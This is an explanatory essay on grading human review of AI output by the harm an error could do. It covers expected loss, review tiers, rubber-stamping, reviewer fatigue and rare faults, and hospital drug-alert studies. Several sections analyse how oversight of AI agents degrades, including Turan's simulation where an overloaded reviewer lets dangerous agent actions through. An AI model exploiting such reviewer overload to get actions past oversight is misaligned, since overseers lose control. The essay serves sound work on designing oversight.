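# Matching Human Review of AI Output to Its Consequences

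## What it means to grade review by consequence

Suppose a hospital uses one AI tool to fix a typo in an internal note and to draft the dose of a drug for a patient. Under uniform review, a person checks both outputs the same way because AI produced both. Under graded review, the amount of checking depends on the harm a mistake could do, so someone qualified checks the dose carefully, while the typo fix gets a light check or none.

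Human review is a common safeguard for AI output. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and companies that sell chatbots tell users to check the answers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) gather many such recommendations in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and warn that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Much depends on who does the checking and how much time they have. Uniform and graded review are two rules for deciding which outputs a person should review and how closely.

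### The parts of consequence

The consequence of an output is the harm an error in it would do if nobody caught it. That harm depends on how severe the error is and how many people it affects. A misspelt word is a small embarrassment, but a tenfold overdose can kill. A wrong dose in one chart reaches one patient, while the same mistake in a template reaches every patient whose doctor uses it.

Reversibility is separate from severity. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), illustrates this with two agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as produce text. An agent that schedules meetings can reschedule them after a mistake, but one that emails people outside the company cannot take the message back. The chance of catching an error later also matters, because an error that someone notices the same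 afternoon usually does less damage than one that stays in a medical record for a year.

It also matters which kind of wrong decision does the harm. With the drug dose, the main danger is approving a bad output. When AI screens loan applications, a wrong approval costs the bank money, but a wrong refusal hurts the applicant. If the bank sends only approvals to a loan officer, the officer won't catch the wrong refusals. Reviewers can also do harm by slowing decisions down. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) point out in *AI and Human Oversight* that an added human check can delay urgent medical decisions.

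In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, Srivastava (2026) records the severity, reach, duration and reversibility of each possible harm, and classes a harm as high-consequence if it is severe or irreversible. Read literally, this rule would also class a misspelt email to a customer as high-consequence, since nobody can unsend it. Irreversibility probably shouldn't count for much unless the harm reaches a minimum severity. Srivastava has not tested the method in practice.

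### Consequence, probability and expected loss

Consequence measures how much harm an error would cause, not how often errors happen. Expected loss is the probability of an error multiplied by that harm. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the hospital's tool gets one typo correction in 50 wrong, at a cost of $1 each time, and one dose in 10,000 wrong, at a cost of $1 million. The typo corrections are 200 times as likely to contain an error, but the expected loss is 2 cents per correction and $100 per dose, so the doses matter 5,000 times as much on that measure.

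Srivastava splits expected loss into three factors: the probability that a failure occurs, the probability that it gets past the safeguards and does harm, and the average severity of that harm. Human review affects the second factor. Srivastava therefore bars organisations from lowering an output's consequence class on the ground that a safeguard exists. Otherwise a manager could classify drug doses as low-consequence because a pharmacist checks them, then use that classification to justify dropping the check.

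The multiplication works only when harm is measured in units that people can sensibly average, such as money or hours of outage, which is why Srivastava excludes legal and reputational harms from it. An average can also obscure a rare catastrophe when most days are harmless.

Writers use these terms differently. IMDA defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists the factors behind each separately. Kandikatla and Radeljić define "decision consequence" to include the probability of harm, its severity, and the chance of detecting the error in time. Under their definition, a rare fatal error and a common trivial one could get the same rating.

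A more practical confusion concerns risk scores, which software assigns to predict how likely an item is to turn out badly. Many systems called "risk-based" sort by such a score, which often measures probability alone. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, show what this leaves out. They built a set of 720 AI-style answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and simulated a reviewer with time to check only a fifth of them. One queue put the most suspicious answers first. The other ranked answers by suspicion multiplied by how easily a reviewer could correct the error and by how serious that type of error was.

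Both queues left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, which was close to the best possible with so few review slots. The second queue included about 102 errors that could be corrected from the source material, compared with 43 for the first. However, it left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because the most serious types were hard to repair and so ranked low even though the formula included severity. The researchers assigned the severity weights themselves, and no human reviewers took part, so the experiment is better evidence about how to build a queue than about how people would perform.

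A cut-off on the AI's confidence has the same weakness. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, shows that a single cut-off is generally not the best choice when errors in some fields do more damage than errors in others. Whoever sets a cut-off has to consider how much damage a mistake would do, as well as how confident the AI is.

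### Levels of review

An organisation that grades its review sorts outputs into tiers and gives everything in a tier the same level of checking. There are five main levels, from heaviest to lightest.

| Level | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers | Two people check separately before the output takes effect | A pharmacist and a nurse each calculate a chemotherapy dose |
| Approval first | One person must agree before the output takes effect | An engineer signs off a repair to a company database |
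| Review afterwards | A person checks each output once it is in use | An editor reads the previous day's automatic corrections |
| Audit sample | A person examines a random selection to estimate how many errors got through | A supervisor checks 100 of the month's password resets |
| No human review | Nobody looks unless someone complains | Spelling fixes in private notes |

A second reviewer adds most when they work independently of the first. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US-based Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe, says it contains five units of insulin and asks a colleague to check. The colleague now expects to see five units and is likely to see that. ISMP cites studies in which double checks detected up to 95% of errors, enough to cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. Other results on its list are much weaker.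 In a 2018 simulation, double checks by nurses caught 33% of dosing errors, against 9% for a single check. A 2019 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double checking is better than single checking. ISMP replied, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, that hospitals should keep using double checks judiciously. It already recommends a graded approach, in which hospitals don't double-check every high-alert drug but use fewer checks and place them where the process is most vulnerable.

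Among the lighter levels of review, checking outputs after they are used can limit the damage from an error but cannot prevent it. An organisation can use an audit sample mainly to learn whether light review is safe for a tier, and only if the sample is random. A reviewer who finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen outputs can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, but can conclude little if the 300 were chosen because they were the easiest to open.

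Much of the literature describes these arrangements by the person's position relative to a "loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from a human on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and looks at overall performance. These terms don't specify how many people check the outputs or what share of the outputs they see.

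IMDA describes how Dayos, which sells office automation software, uses several levels of review for an AI agent that handles its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. People handle the remaining 10%, including security changes, without the agent. This is an option for any task where an AI error that got past careful review would do too much harm.

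The bottom tier includes requests for access to systems, which Dayos treats as fully reversible. That seems too generous, because an administrator can revoke access granted by mistake, but by then the person may have read files they shouldn't have seen.

### Rubber-stamping, alert fatigue and automation bias

Assigning a level of review does not guarantee that anyone examines the output, because a reviewer can rubber-stamp it, approving it without examining it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, calls this "ceremonial" sign-off and distinguishes it from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. It warns that when every output needs approval, approval tends to become ceremonial if reviewers have too much to do or the AI writes fluently.

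Alert fatigue is one route to rubber-stamping. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes clinicians who become desensitised to warnings because there are so many and most do not matter, and who then miss the few that do. Despite the name, the problem may not be tiredness. In a 2017 study that AHRQ PSNet summarises, primary care clinicians overrode more alerts when a patient had several, but their overall workload made no difference.

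Automation bias can affect even a fresh, attentive reviewer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People with this bias miss problems the system failed to flag and act on its bad advice. A dermatologist may study an image carefully, then abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's wrong one. Sending that dermatologist fewer cases would not obviously help, but asking for a diagnosis before showing the AI's might, since people agree more readily with a machine when they see its decision first.

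An approval rate alone isn't enough to tell these problems apart, or to tell whether there is a problem at all. Anthropic, for instance, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of its coding agent's permission prompts. A reviewer with the same approval rate would stop 30 outputs in 1,000. If those 30 were the only faulty ones, the catch rate, meaning the share of faulty outputs stopped or corrected, is 100%. If they were 30 of 100 faulty outputs, it is 30%. If the reviewer chose the 30 at random, it would be about 3%, however many outputs were faulty.

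IMDA suggests that organisations watch for low override rates and very short response times as possible signs of rubber-stamping or automation bias. These are useful hints, but an expert would also respond quickly to an easy case. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend the more direct test of slipping outputs with known faults into the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop.

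### The case for uniform review

The first advantage of uniform review is simplicity. Everyone can remember a rule that a person checks all AI output, and an auditor can easily find out whether staff followed it. One firm in IMDA's collection of case studies treats all AI-generated content as a first draft, which a human reviewer must refine and approve before anyone relies on it.

Uniform review is also hard to game, because all work gets the same review however it is described or divided. Once lighter review is available for some work, people in a hurry have a reason to describe theirs as low-stakes, or to split a large change into small ones that each look harmless.

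Most importantly, nobody has to predict which output will matter. Graded review depends on that prediction, and a wrong one causes misrouting, where a high-consequence output lands in a tier that gets little or no checking. The opening example is less clear-cut than it looks. A typo correction in an internal note might change "15 mg" to "1.5 mg", and a nurse might then copy the new figure into a chart. IMDA gives a similar supply-chain case, in which an AI system invents an inventory figure and later steps order the wrong amount of stock. Prediction is harder still for general-purpose agents. Reid and colleagues observe that nobody can list in advance everything such an agent might do, which makes it difficult to sort its actions into tiers.

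But review takes time, and a shortage of time affects how reviewers work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many began by checking every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as looking for points the AI had wrongly awarded, concentrating on borderline grades, or focusing on the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Reviewers who cannot check everything will make some of their own choices about what to check, and they may not base those choices on potential harm.

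## Limited attention and the arithmetic of review

Reviewers who cannot check everything need a way to decide what is worth checking. For a single output, expected loss gives a simple rule. Review the output when:

probability of an error × harm × catch rate > cost of the review

The rule includes the catch rate because a review prevents losses only from the errors the reviewer catches. In the hospital example, the expected loss was $100 per drug dose and 2 cents per typo correction. Suppose a pharmacist's check costs $5 and catches 80% of errors. Checking a dose then prevents $80 of expected loss, while checking a typo correction prevents 1.6 cents. If the pharmacist caught only 4% of wrong doses, the check would prevent $4 of expected loss, less than its $5 cost, even though the doses would be just as dangerous. The hospital would then need a better check or have to stop using AI for doses.

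Catch rates can be low even among experts. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, planted errors in the ratings and asked experts to verify them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. False alarms add work because someone has to deal with them. If 5% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer with these rates who checks 1,000 outputs will catch 22 of the 50 faulty ones and object to 95 correct ones.

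### A fixed budget

Most organisations have a fixed number of reviewers with limited hours, but the rule applies to each output separately, as if an organisation could add review whenever it was worthwhile. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses this limit as an inequality in which the number of outputs multiplied by the review time each one needs cannot exceed the reviewers' total time. Beyond that limit, some outputs get no review or all of them get less, so the catch rate falls while the number of errors grows.

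Naito's model is theoretical but draws on evidence from patent offices. After a promotion, examiners get fewer hours for each application. They search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

When reviewers have a fixed amount of time, checking one output leaves them less time to check others. It therefore makes sense to compare outputs by how much loss a minute of review would prevent.

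In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day, and 5% of them are faulty. An error would do 1,000 units of harm in any of 20 serious outputs and 1 unit in any of the other 980. Without review, the expected harm is 1,049 units a day. One reviewer has 300 minutes a day to check the outputs.

| Policy | Minutes per output | Catch rate | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: all 1,000 outputs | 0.3 | 15% | **892** |
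| Graded: 20 serious outputs | 10 | 80% | 200 |
| Graded: 50 minor outputs | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| Graded: other 930 minor outputs | 0 | 0% | 47 |
| Graded: total | | | **248** |

Both policies use all 300 minutes, but graded review leaves less than a third as much expected loss. Reviewing serious outputs prevents 4 units of loss per minute, compared with about 0.01 for minor ones.

Graded review also catches fewer errors, only about 2 faulty outputs on an average day compared with 7.5 under uniform review. A manager who judged reviewers by the number of errors they found would choose uniform review, even though it lets through more than three times as much harm.

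Under the graded policy, the reviewer spends 100 minutes on minor outputs and prevents only 1.25 units of loss. Spending that time on the serious outputs instead would prevent more loss if it raised the catch rate there by even a fifth of a percentage point. The main reason to keep checking minor outputs is to have an audit sample that can show whether any of them are really serious.

Hiring could in principle remove the need to choose, but spending ten minutes on every output would take about 33 reviewers. Naito also calculates that if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed staff delays the overload by only 2.6 years.

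### How much misrouting graded review can stand

So far, the example assumes that someone has correctly identified all 20 serious outputs. Each serious output that instead ends up among those nobody checks adds 40 units to the expected loss, because a reviewer would have had an 80% chance of catching an error in it.

| Serious outputs misrouted | Expected loss under graded review |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 248 |
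| 2 of 20 | 328 |
| 5 of 20 | 448 |
| 10 of 20 | 648 |
| 16 of 20 | 888 |
| 17 of 20 | 928 |

Uniform review leaves an expected loss of 892, so graded review does better until about 80% of the serious outputs are misrouted. But beating uniform review is a low standard. With just five serious outputs misrouted, the expected loss is 80% higher than with perfect sorting, and those five account for more than half of the total. An organisation in that position would gain more from better sorting than from more careful reviewers.

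### Which assumptions do the work

The most important assumption is that harm is very concentrated. The 20 serious outputs make up 2% of the total but account for 95% of the expected loss. If an error in one of them did 10 units of harm instead of 1,000, uniform review would leave a loss of 50.2 and graded review 49.8, a difference that hardly justifies sorting the outputs.

The catch rates matter almost as much. Uniform review would work better if an 18-second glance caught 77% of errors, and a glance might be enough for some errors, such as a letter addressed to the wrong person. Uniform review would also work better if ten minutes of study caught no more than a glance does. Graded review has the advantage only when people can find the errors but need time to do so.

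In the example, extra review time has diminishing returns. The first 18 seconds on an output give a 15% chance of catching an error, while ten minutes give an 80% chance, a much lower return per minute. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports the same general pattern in a test of AI reviewers, which checked AI drafts against company accounts by looking up one line at a time. A reviewer allowed a single lookup caught a third of the planted errors, and further lookups added less and less. The test did not involve people, but diminishing returns seem likely for them too. If all outputs were equally harmful, diminishing returns would be a reason to spread attention thinly. Graded review does better in the example because the difference in harm is large enough to outweigh them.

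The example also assumes that the reviewer's catch rate depends only on the time spent on each output. The rate can also vary with how many outputs the reviewer has already checked that day and how common faults are in the queue.

### Reviewers who tire

Researchers have studied the first problem mainly through learning to defer, which trains software to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. In the standard version, the software estimates how likely it and the person each are to be right, and assigns the case to the one more likely to be right. This usually treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it divides the work by probability of error without considering the consequences. It also assumes that the person is as accurate at the end of the day as at the beginning.

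Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, replace that fixed accuracy with a curve in which the expert improves during a short warm-up, peaks, then declines along an S-shaped path to a minimum. In their simulations with images of colon tissue, the expert starts at 80–90% accuracy, peaks at 90–100% within the first ten images, and eventually falls to 60–70%. Fatigue grows with every image sent to the expert, but not with those the software handles, and the expert does not recover until the next session.

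The researchers trained a system to account for this accumulated workload. It beat four existing methods on all four sets of images, although its lead on the colon images was small, with an overall score of 84.1 against 83.2 for the next best. When the simulated expert tired, dividing the cases between expert and software worked better than giving them all to either one, but it brought no clear improvement when the expert stayed accurate throughout.

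All the experts in these experiments were simulated, but the researchers also tried a performance curve from a study of people reading mammograms. The share of cancers those readers detected fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings, with no warm-up. Psychologists call this kind of decline during a long task the vigilance decrement.

Performance can decline in other ways. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They were raising more false alarms, which is a different problem from missing cancers. Mou and colleagues therefore don't assume that performance follows a particular curve. Their system tracks the expert's recent record and adjusts how many cases it sends them. But it gets results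 only for those cases, so if it sends few, it may not detect that the expert has recovered.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea of a tiring reviewer to AI agents that write and run code. An automatic guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run immediately, and the rest go to a person. If that person never tired or made mistakes, the best policy on Turan's figures would be to send them almost every action, because letting through an action that should be blocked is counted as 50 times as bad as interrupting someone over a safe one.

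Turan then gives the reviewer a limited capacity, C. Reliability, meaning the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, follows this formula:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

Load is the number of actions the reviewer has already handled. With C set at 25, the reviewer's reliability is 100% up to a load of 25, then falls by two percentage points with each further action. It reaches 20% at a load of 65 and stays there.

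A guard that sends too few actions to the human reviewer lets dangerous ones run without review. If it sends too many, the reviewer is worn out by the time the dangerous ones arrive and may miss them. Turan tried different thresholds for sending actions to the reviewer on a set of 125 actions to find the best balance.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is sent |
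|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer starts to tire after 25 actions, the best policy still sends them 80 actions (64% of the total) and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending everything lets 57% through, so more review can make the system less safe. The best policy exceeds the reviewer's capacity because the guard was poor at recognising danger in this deliberately difficult set, and even an exhausted reviewer was often better than none.

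This result follows from the curve Turan assumed, as Turan acknowledges. No human reviewers took part, and one person labelled all 125 actions. When three AI personas stood in for other reviewers, their majority view matched those labels only 74% of the time. The percentages also give equal weight to every dangerous action, whether it needed blocking or only approval.

The order of the queue matters too, because in Turan's formula an action's chance of being caught depends only on how many the reviewer handled before it. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end would not weaken the earlier checks. But agents propose actions one after another, and a person often has to answer each before the work can continue. The simulation shows how excessive review could backfire. Measurements of people answering a coding agent's prompts, covered in a later section,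 are a better guide to how much reviewers' performance actually declines.

### Faults that are rare

The second problem can affect a reviewer who has just started work. In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people searching images are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments raised miss rates from about 10% to 30–40% just by making targets rarer.

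WBUR (2011) illustrates Wolfe's results with 20 X-rayed bags that contain weapons. A typical searcher misses about four of them when they are in a pile of 40 bags, and eight or nine when they are in a pile of 1,000.

Experienced professionals show the effect too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report on a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, says that mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists similar findings for airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

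This gives graded review a possible advantage besides saving time. If someone could remove 960 harmless bags from the pile of 1,000, weapons would go from 2% of the pile to 50%, and the searcher would miss four or five fewer weapons, even though they would be no easier to see. Misrouting can cancel this gain too. If the sorting also removed five or six of the bags with weapons, as many weapons would get through as before.

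For AI output, the effect depends on what "harmless" means. Removing outputs that are unlikely to contain an error makes faults more common among the rest, but removing outputs where an error would do little harm may not. In the worked example, 5% of both the serious and the minor outputs are faulty, so sorting leaves the overall fault rate unchanged. It does raise the rate of serious faults from 0.1% to 5%, because the one serious fault the reviewer can expect is now among 20 outputs instead of 1,000.

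That difference probably matters, because people respond to how common each kind of target is. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In graded review, too, a reviewer may miss a dangerous kind of fault that almost never appears, even when the queue has plenty of other faults.

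### Why rarity is different from tiredness

A break can help a reviewer who is tired from working for a long time, but it does not change how rare the targets in the queue are. The best evidence for separating the effects of tiredness and rarity comes from experiments that mix common and rare targets in one session. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for particular objects and for anything in certain categories, such as animals. They missed 23% of the category targets when the two types were equally common, and 37.5% when category targets were rarer. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* also found that people missed more of the rarer target in a mixed session. General tiredness should affect both types, so it cannot easily explain why people do worse on the rarer one.

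The tasks also differ in how long the signal stays visible. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that classic vigilance experiments use brief signals, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss one. A medical image stays in view until the reader moves on, and so does most AI output.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on what happens when targets become rare. People could tell rare targets from other items about as well as common ones, but they wanted stronger evidence before reporting them. This shift was large on average, though effects tended to be larger in small studies, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most reviewers of AI output don't get such quick feedback, so their shift may be smaller than the one measured in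 the laboratory.

If rarity mainly changes how much evidence people want before flagging a fault, reviewers should catch more faults and raise more false alarms when faults are more common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this pattern among people labelling images to train AI. In one condition where only 10% of the images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets. Combining several people's votes made the results worse because most people made the same mistake. A second reviewer may therefore help less than expected when both reviewers work through the same queue of mostly sound outputs.

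People may miss rare targets partly because searching for them is boring and their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others, and the researchers regularly asked them whether their minds had been wandering. People who saw few targets reported more mind wandering and missed a larger share of the targets, and mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. Dewis and colleagues think rarity also has a direct effect, which would fit the experiments with mixed targets. In either case, a queue with fewer harmless items should help.

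There may be a limit to how far an organisation should concentrate faulty output in what its reviewers see. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people classified 150 galaxy images that an AI had passed to them. Those whose images came mostly from one class made more mistakes on that class, the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. The researchers suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers when the same one kept coming up. A reviewer who finds fault after fault might likewise start approving some. Telling reviewers roughly what mix to expect could help, though the study did not test this.

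All of these experiments on rarity used images, and most used simple ones. A person checking a contract or a code change has to understand it as well as look at it, so the miss rates are unlikely to carry over exactly, though the direction of the effect is more likely to hold.

The problem is also difficult to fix without changing the queue. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the effect, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. Planting known faults in a queue, which some organisations may do anyway to measure catch rates, could work similarly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people detected rare targets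 faster and more accurately when those targets earned a higher reward, but when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger influence. Telling reviewers that a rare fault is especially serious may therefore help, but they are still likely to miss it more often than a common one.

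## Drug-interaction alerts in hospitals

Hospitals probably have the longest record of people answering frequent machine warnings. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software checks it against the patient's other drugs and warns the doctor if the combination is on a list of those known to be harmful. The first such alerts at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, date to 1996, according to *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006). Most of these systems follow fixed rules and don't use machine learning.

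Drug-interaction alerts also reverse the usual roles in AI review, because the doctor makes the decision and the software checks it. The record therefore shows how people respond when software repeatedly interrupts them to confirm a decision, and whether they take serious alerts more seriously when there are fewer minor ones. It can't show how well people check AI output.

### What an override is

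*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a typical system, which Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore used in 2013. When a doctor tried to sign an order that triggered an alert, a window opened and blocked further work until the doctor clicked either "Erase Order", which accepted the warning and cancelled the drug, or "Override", which let the order through. If a drug triggered several warnings, they all appeared in one window in the same font and colour, so a warning about a dangerous combination looked the same as one about a duplicate order. About a quarter of drug orders triggered at least one alert, and staff accepted only 5% of the alerts.

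Clinicians often override drug alerts, and have done so for years. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, cites a 2006 finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that 5.1 million prescriptions at two other Saudi hospitals produced 4.4 million alerts of all kinds, and that staff overrode 95% of the alerts.

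### Sorting alerts by severity

The best-known evidence for grading these alerts comes from *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009), which compared two teaching hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions. One hospital presented alerts differently according to severity, and the other presented them all alike. The study covered 71,350 alerts logged from February 2004 to February 2005.

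| Severity of alert | Accepted at the tiered hospital | Accepted at the untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The tiered hospital used a "hard stop" for the most severe alerts, which doctors could not override, so the 100% is less impressive than it looks. Paterno's 2006 study of outpatient clinics in the same hospital group explains how the tiers worked.

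| Tier | What the clinician had to do | Share of alerts in the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Remove one of the two drugs | 0.4% |
| Level 2 | Remove a drug or give a reason for keeping both | 22.7% |
| Level 3 | Nothing, as the warning only appeared on the screen | 76.9% |

Paterno states that acceptance at Level 1 was 100% because the system required it, so the figure doesn't show how carefully doctors read the warning. The 34% acceptance rate at the other hospital is more informative because doctors there were free to choose, and they went ahead with about two-thirds of the combinations in the most severe group.

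A hard stop makes sense when the right answer is the same for nearly every patient. The most common Level 1 alert in the clinics was for sildenafil (Viagra) with a nitrate, a type of heart drug, and doctors should not combine them, according to every source Paterno checked. But a hard stop prevents the doctor from overruling the software when it is wrong. The 2025 review of prescribing alerts warns of a "near hard stop" that caused clinically important delays in treatment. Paterno notes that the hospital group used hard stops sparingly, and the clinics had only 73 Level 1 alerts in a year.

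The moderately severe alerts allow a fairer comparison, since doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors at the tiered hospital still accepted these alerts at almost three times the rate. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide from a presentation of these results, suggests that they had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. That is plausible, but the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the comparison can't separate the effect of fewer interruptions from the effect of marking some alerts as more serious.

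In 2015 Brigham and Women's Hospital, part of the same group, did something close to the reverse of this experiment. Its outpatient clinics switched from three tiers like those in the table to a commercial record system in which alerts of every severity interrupted the doctor, who could override any of them. Only a colour, an icon and a label distinguished the tiers. Interruptions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 drug orders. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, largely because the hard stops were gone, but acceptance of medium-severity alerts also fell, from 29.3% to 7.5%.

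The new system used a longer list of interactions, so some of the extra overrides were probably sensible. The longer list cannot be the whole explanation, because doctors also became less likely to accept warnings about the same pairs of drugs. For the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole, acceptance fell from 29.6% to 8.9%. The new alerts also came later, when the doctor was about to sign, and a doctor could dismiss a whole batch with one click.

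### Whether the number of alerts causes overrides

Nine months after the switch, Brigham turned off the least severe alerts, which halved the number of times interaction alerts interrupted doctors. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of medium-severity alerts from 6.9% to 9.2%. The number of alerts therefore seems to matter, but halving it reversed only a small part of the earlier drop in acceptance. Doctors who have learned to ignore a system may not start trusting it again just because it interrupts them less.

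Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, went further and concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to overrides. They examined four days of orders by 461 physicians in a US hospital system. The physicians overrode 93% of 2,455 alerts, and those who saw more alerts were not significantly more likely to override them. The number of alerts accounted for only 3% of the variation in override rates (R² = 0.03).

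This is weak evidence against alert fatigue. The physicians averaged only 1.3 alerts a day, so the study is little guide to how someone who sees 30 would respond. If everyone had learned to click "override" after years of irrelevant warnings, differences in the number of alerts over four days would not reveal it. The p-value of 0.41 is also a little odd, because an R² of 0.03 among 461 physicians would normally be statistically significant. This suggests that the calculation used far fewer data points. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* breaks down the same data and shows that more than half of the alerts concerned allergies.

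The study does show that a low number of alerts is not enough to make people accept them. The hospital system had already worked hard to reduce its alerts, but physicians still overrode 95% of those about drug interactions.

Studies that found an effect of alert volume also have weaknesses. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* followed doctors at one hospital for 18 months and found that override rates rose more among those who received more alerts. Following people over time is a better way to detect a habit forming, but doctors who get many alerts may also get more irrelevant ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study of British nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. That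 study collected data at only one point in time and relied partly on the nurses' own accounts.

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview stopped showing drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity but kept the severe ones. Researchers looked at orders that had triggered only one alert so they could tell which warning a doctor was responding to.

| | Five months before | Five months after |
|---|---|---|
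| Interaction alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Accepted | 398 | 175 |
| Acceptance rate | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Acceptance rose by only 1.8 percentage points, a relative increase of 85.7%, and even this small rise may not mean that doctors paid more attention. The researchers could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period, so they compared a mixture of both with severe alerts alone. If there were about as many severe alerts before the change as after it, and doctors accepted 3.9% of them in both periods, they would have accepted about 1.5% of the intermediate alerts. Removing the intermediate alerts would then have produced the same rise with no change in behaviour.

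Doctors did not respond better to other warnings, which suggests that fewer interruptions had not made them more attentive. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

### Sending alerts to someone else

A hospital can also change who receives the alert. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles published between 2007 and 2017. In the 22 studies that checked patients' records for a change in the prescription, prescribers accepted an average of 39% of the advice delivered by interrupting pop-ups and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways. Of the alternatives, only tailoring alerts to people's roles appeared to help, usually by sending them to a pharmacist, who then advised the doctor. Tiering did not appear to raise acceptance.

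Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists filter out irrelevant warnings and that doctors accept advice more readily from a polite colleague than from a pop-up. Both explanations seem reasonable, but only four of the 22 studies sent alerts to pharmacists. Some of those alerts concerned antibiotics or doses for patients with weak kidneys, and advice on these may be easier to accept.

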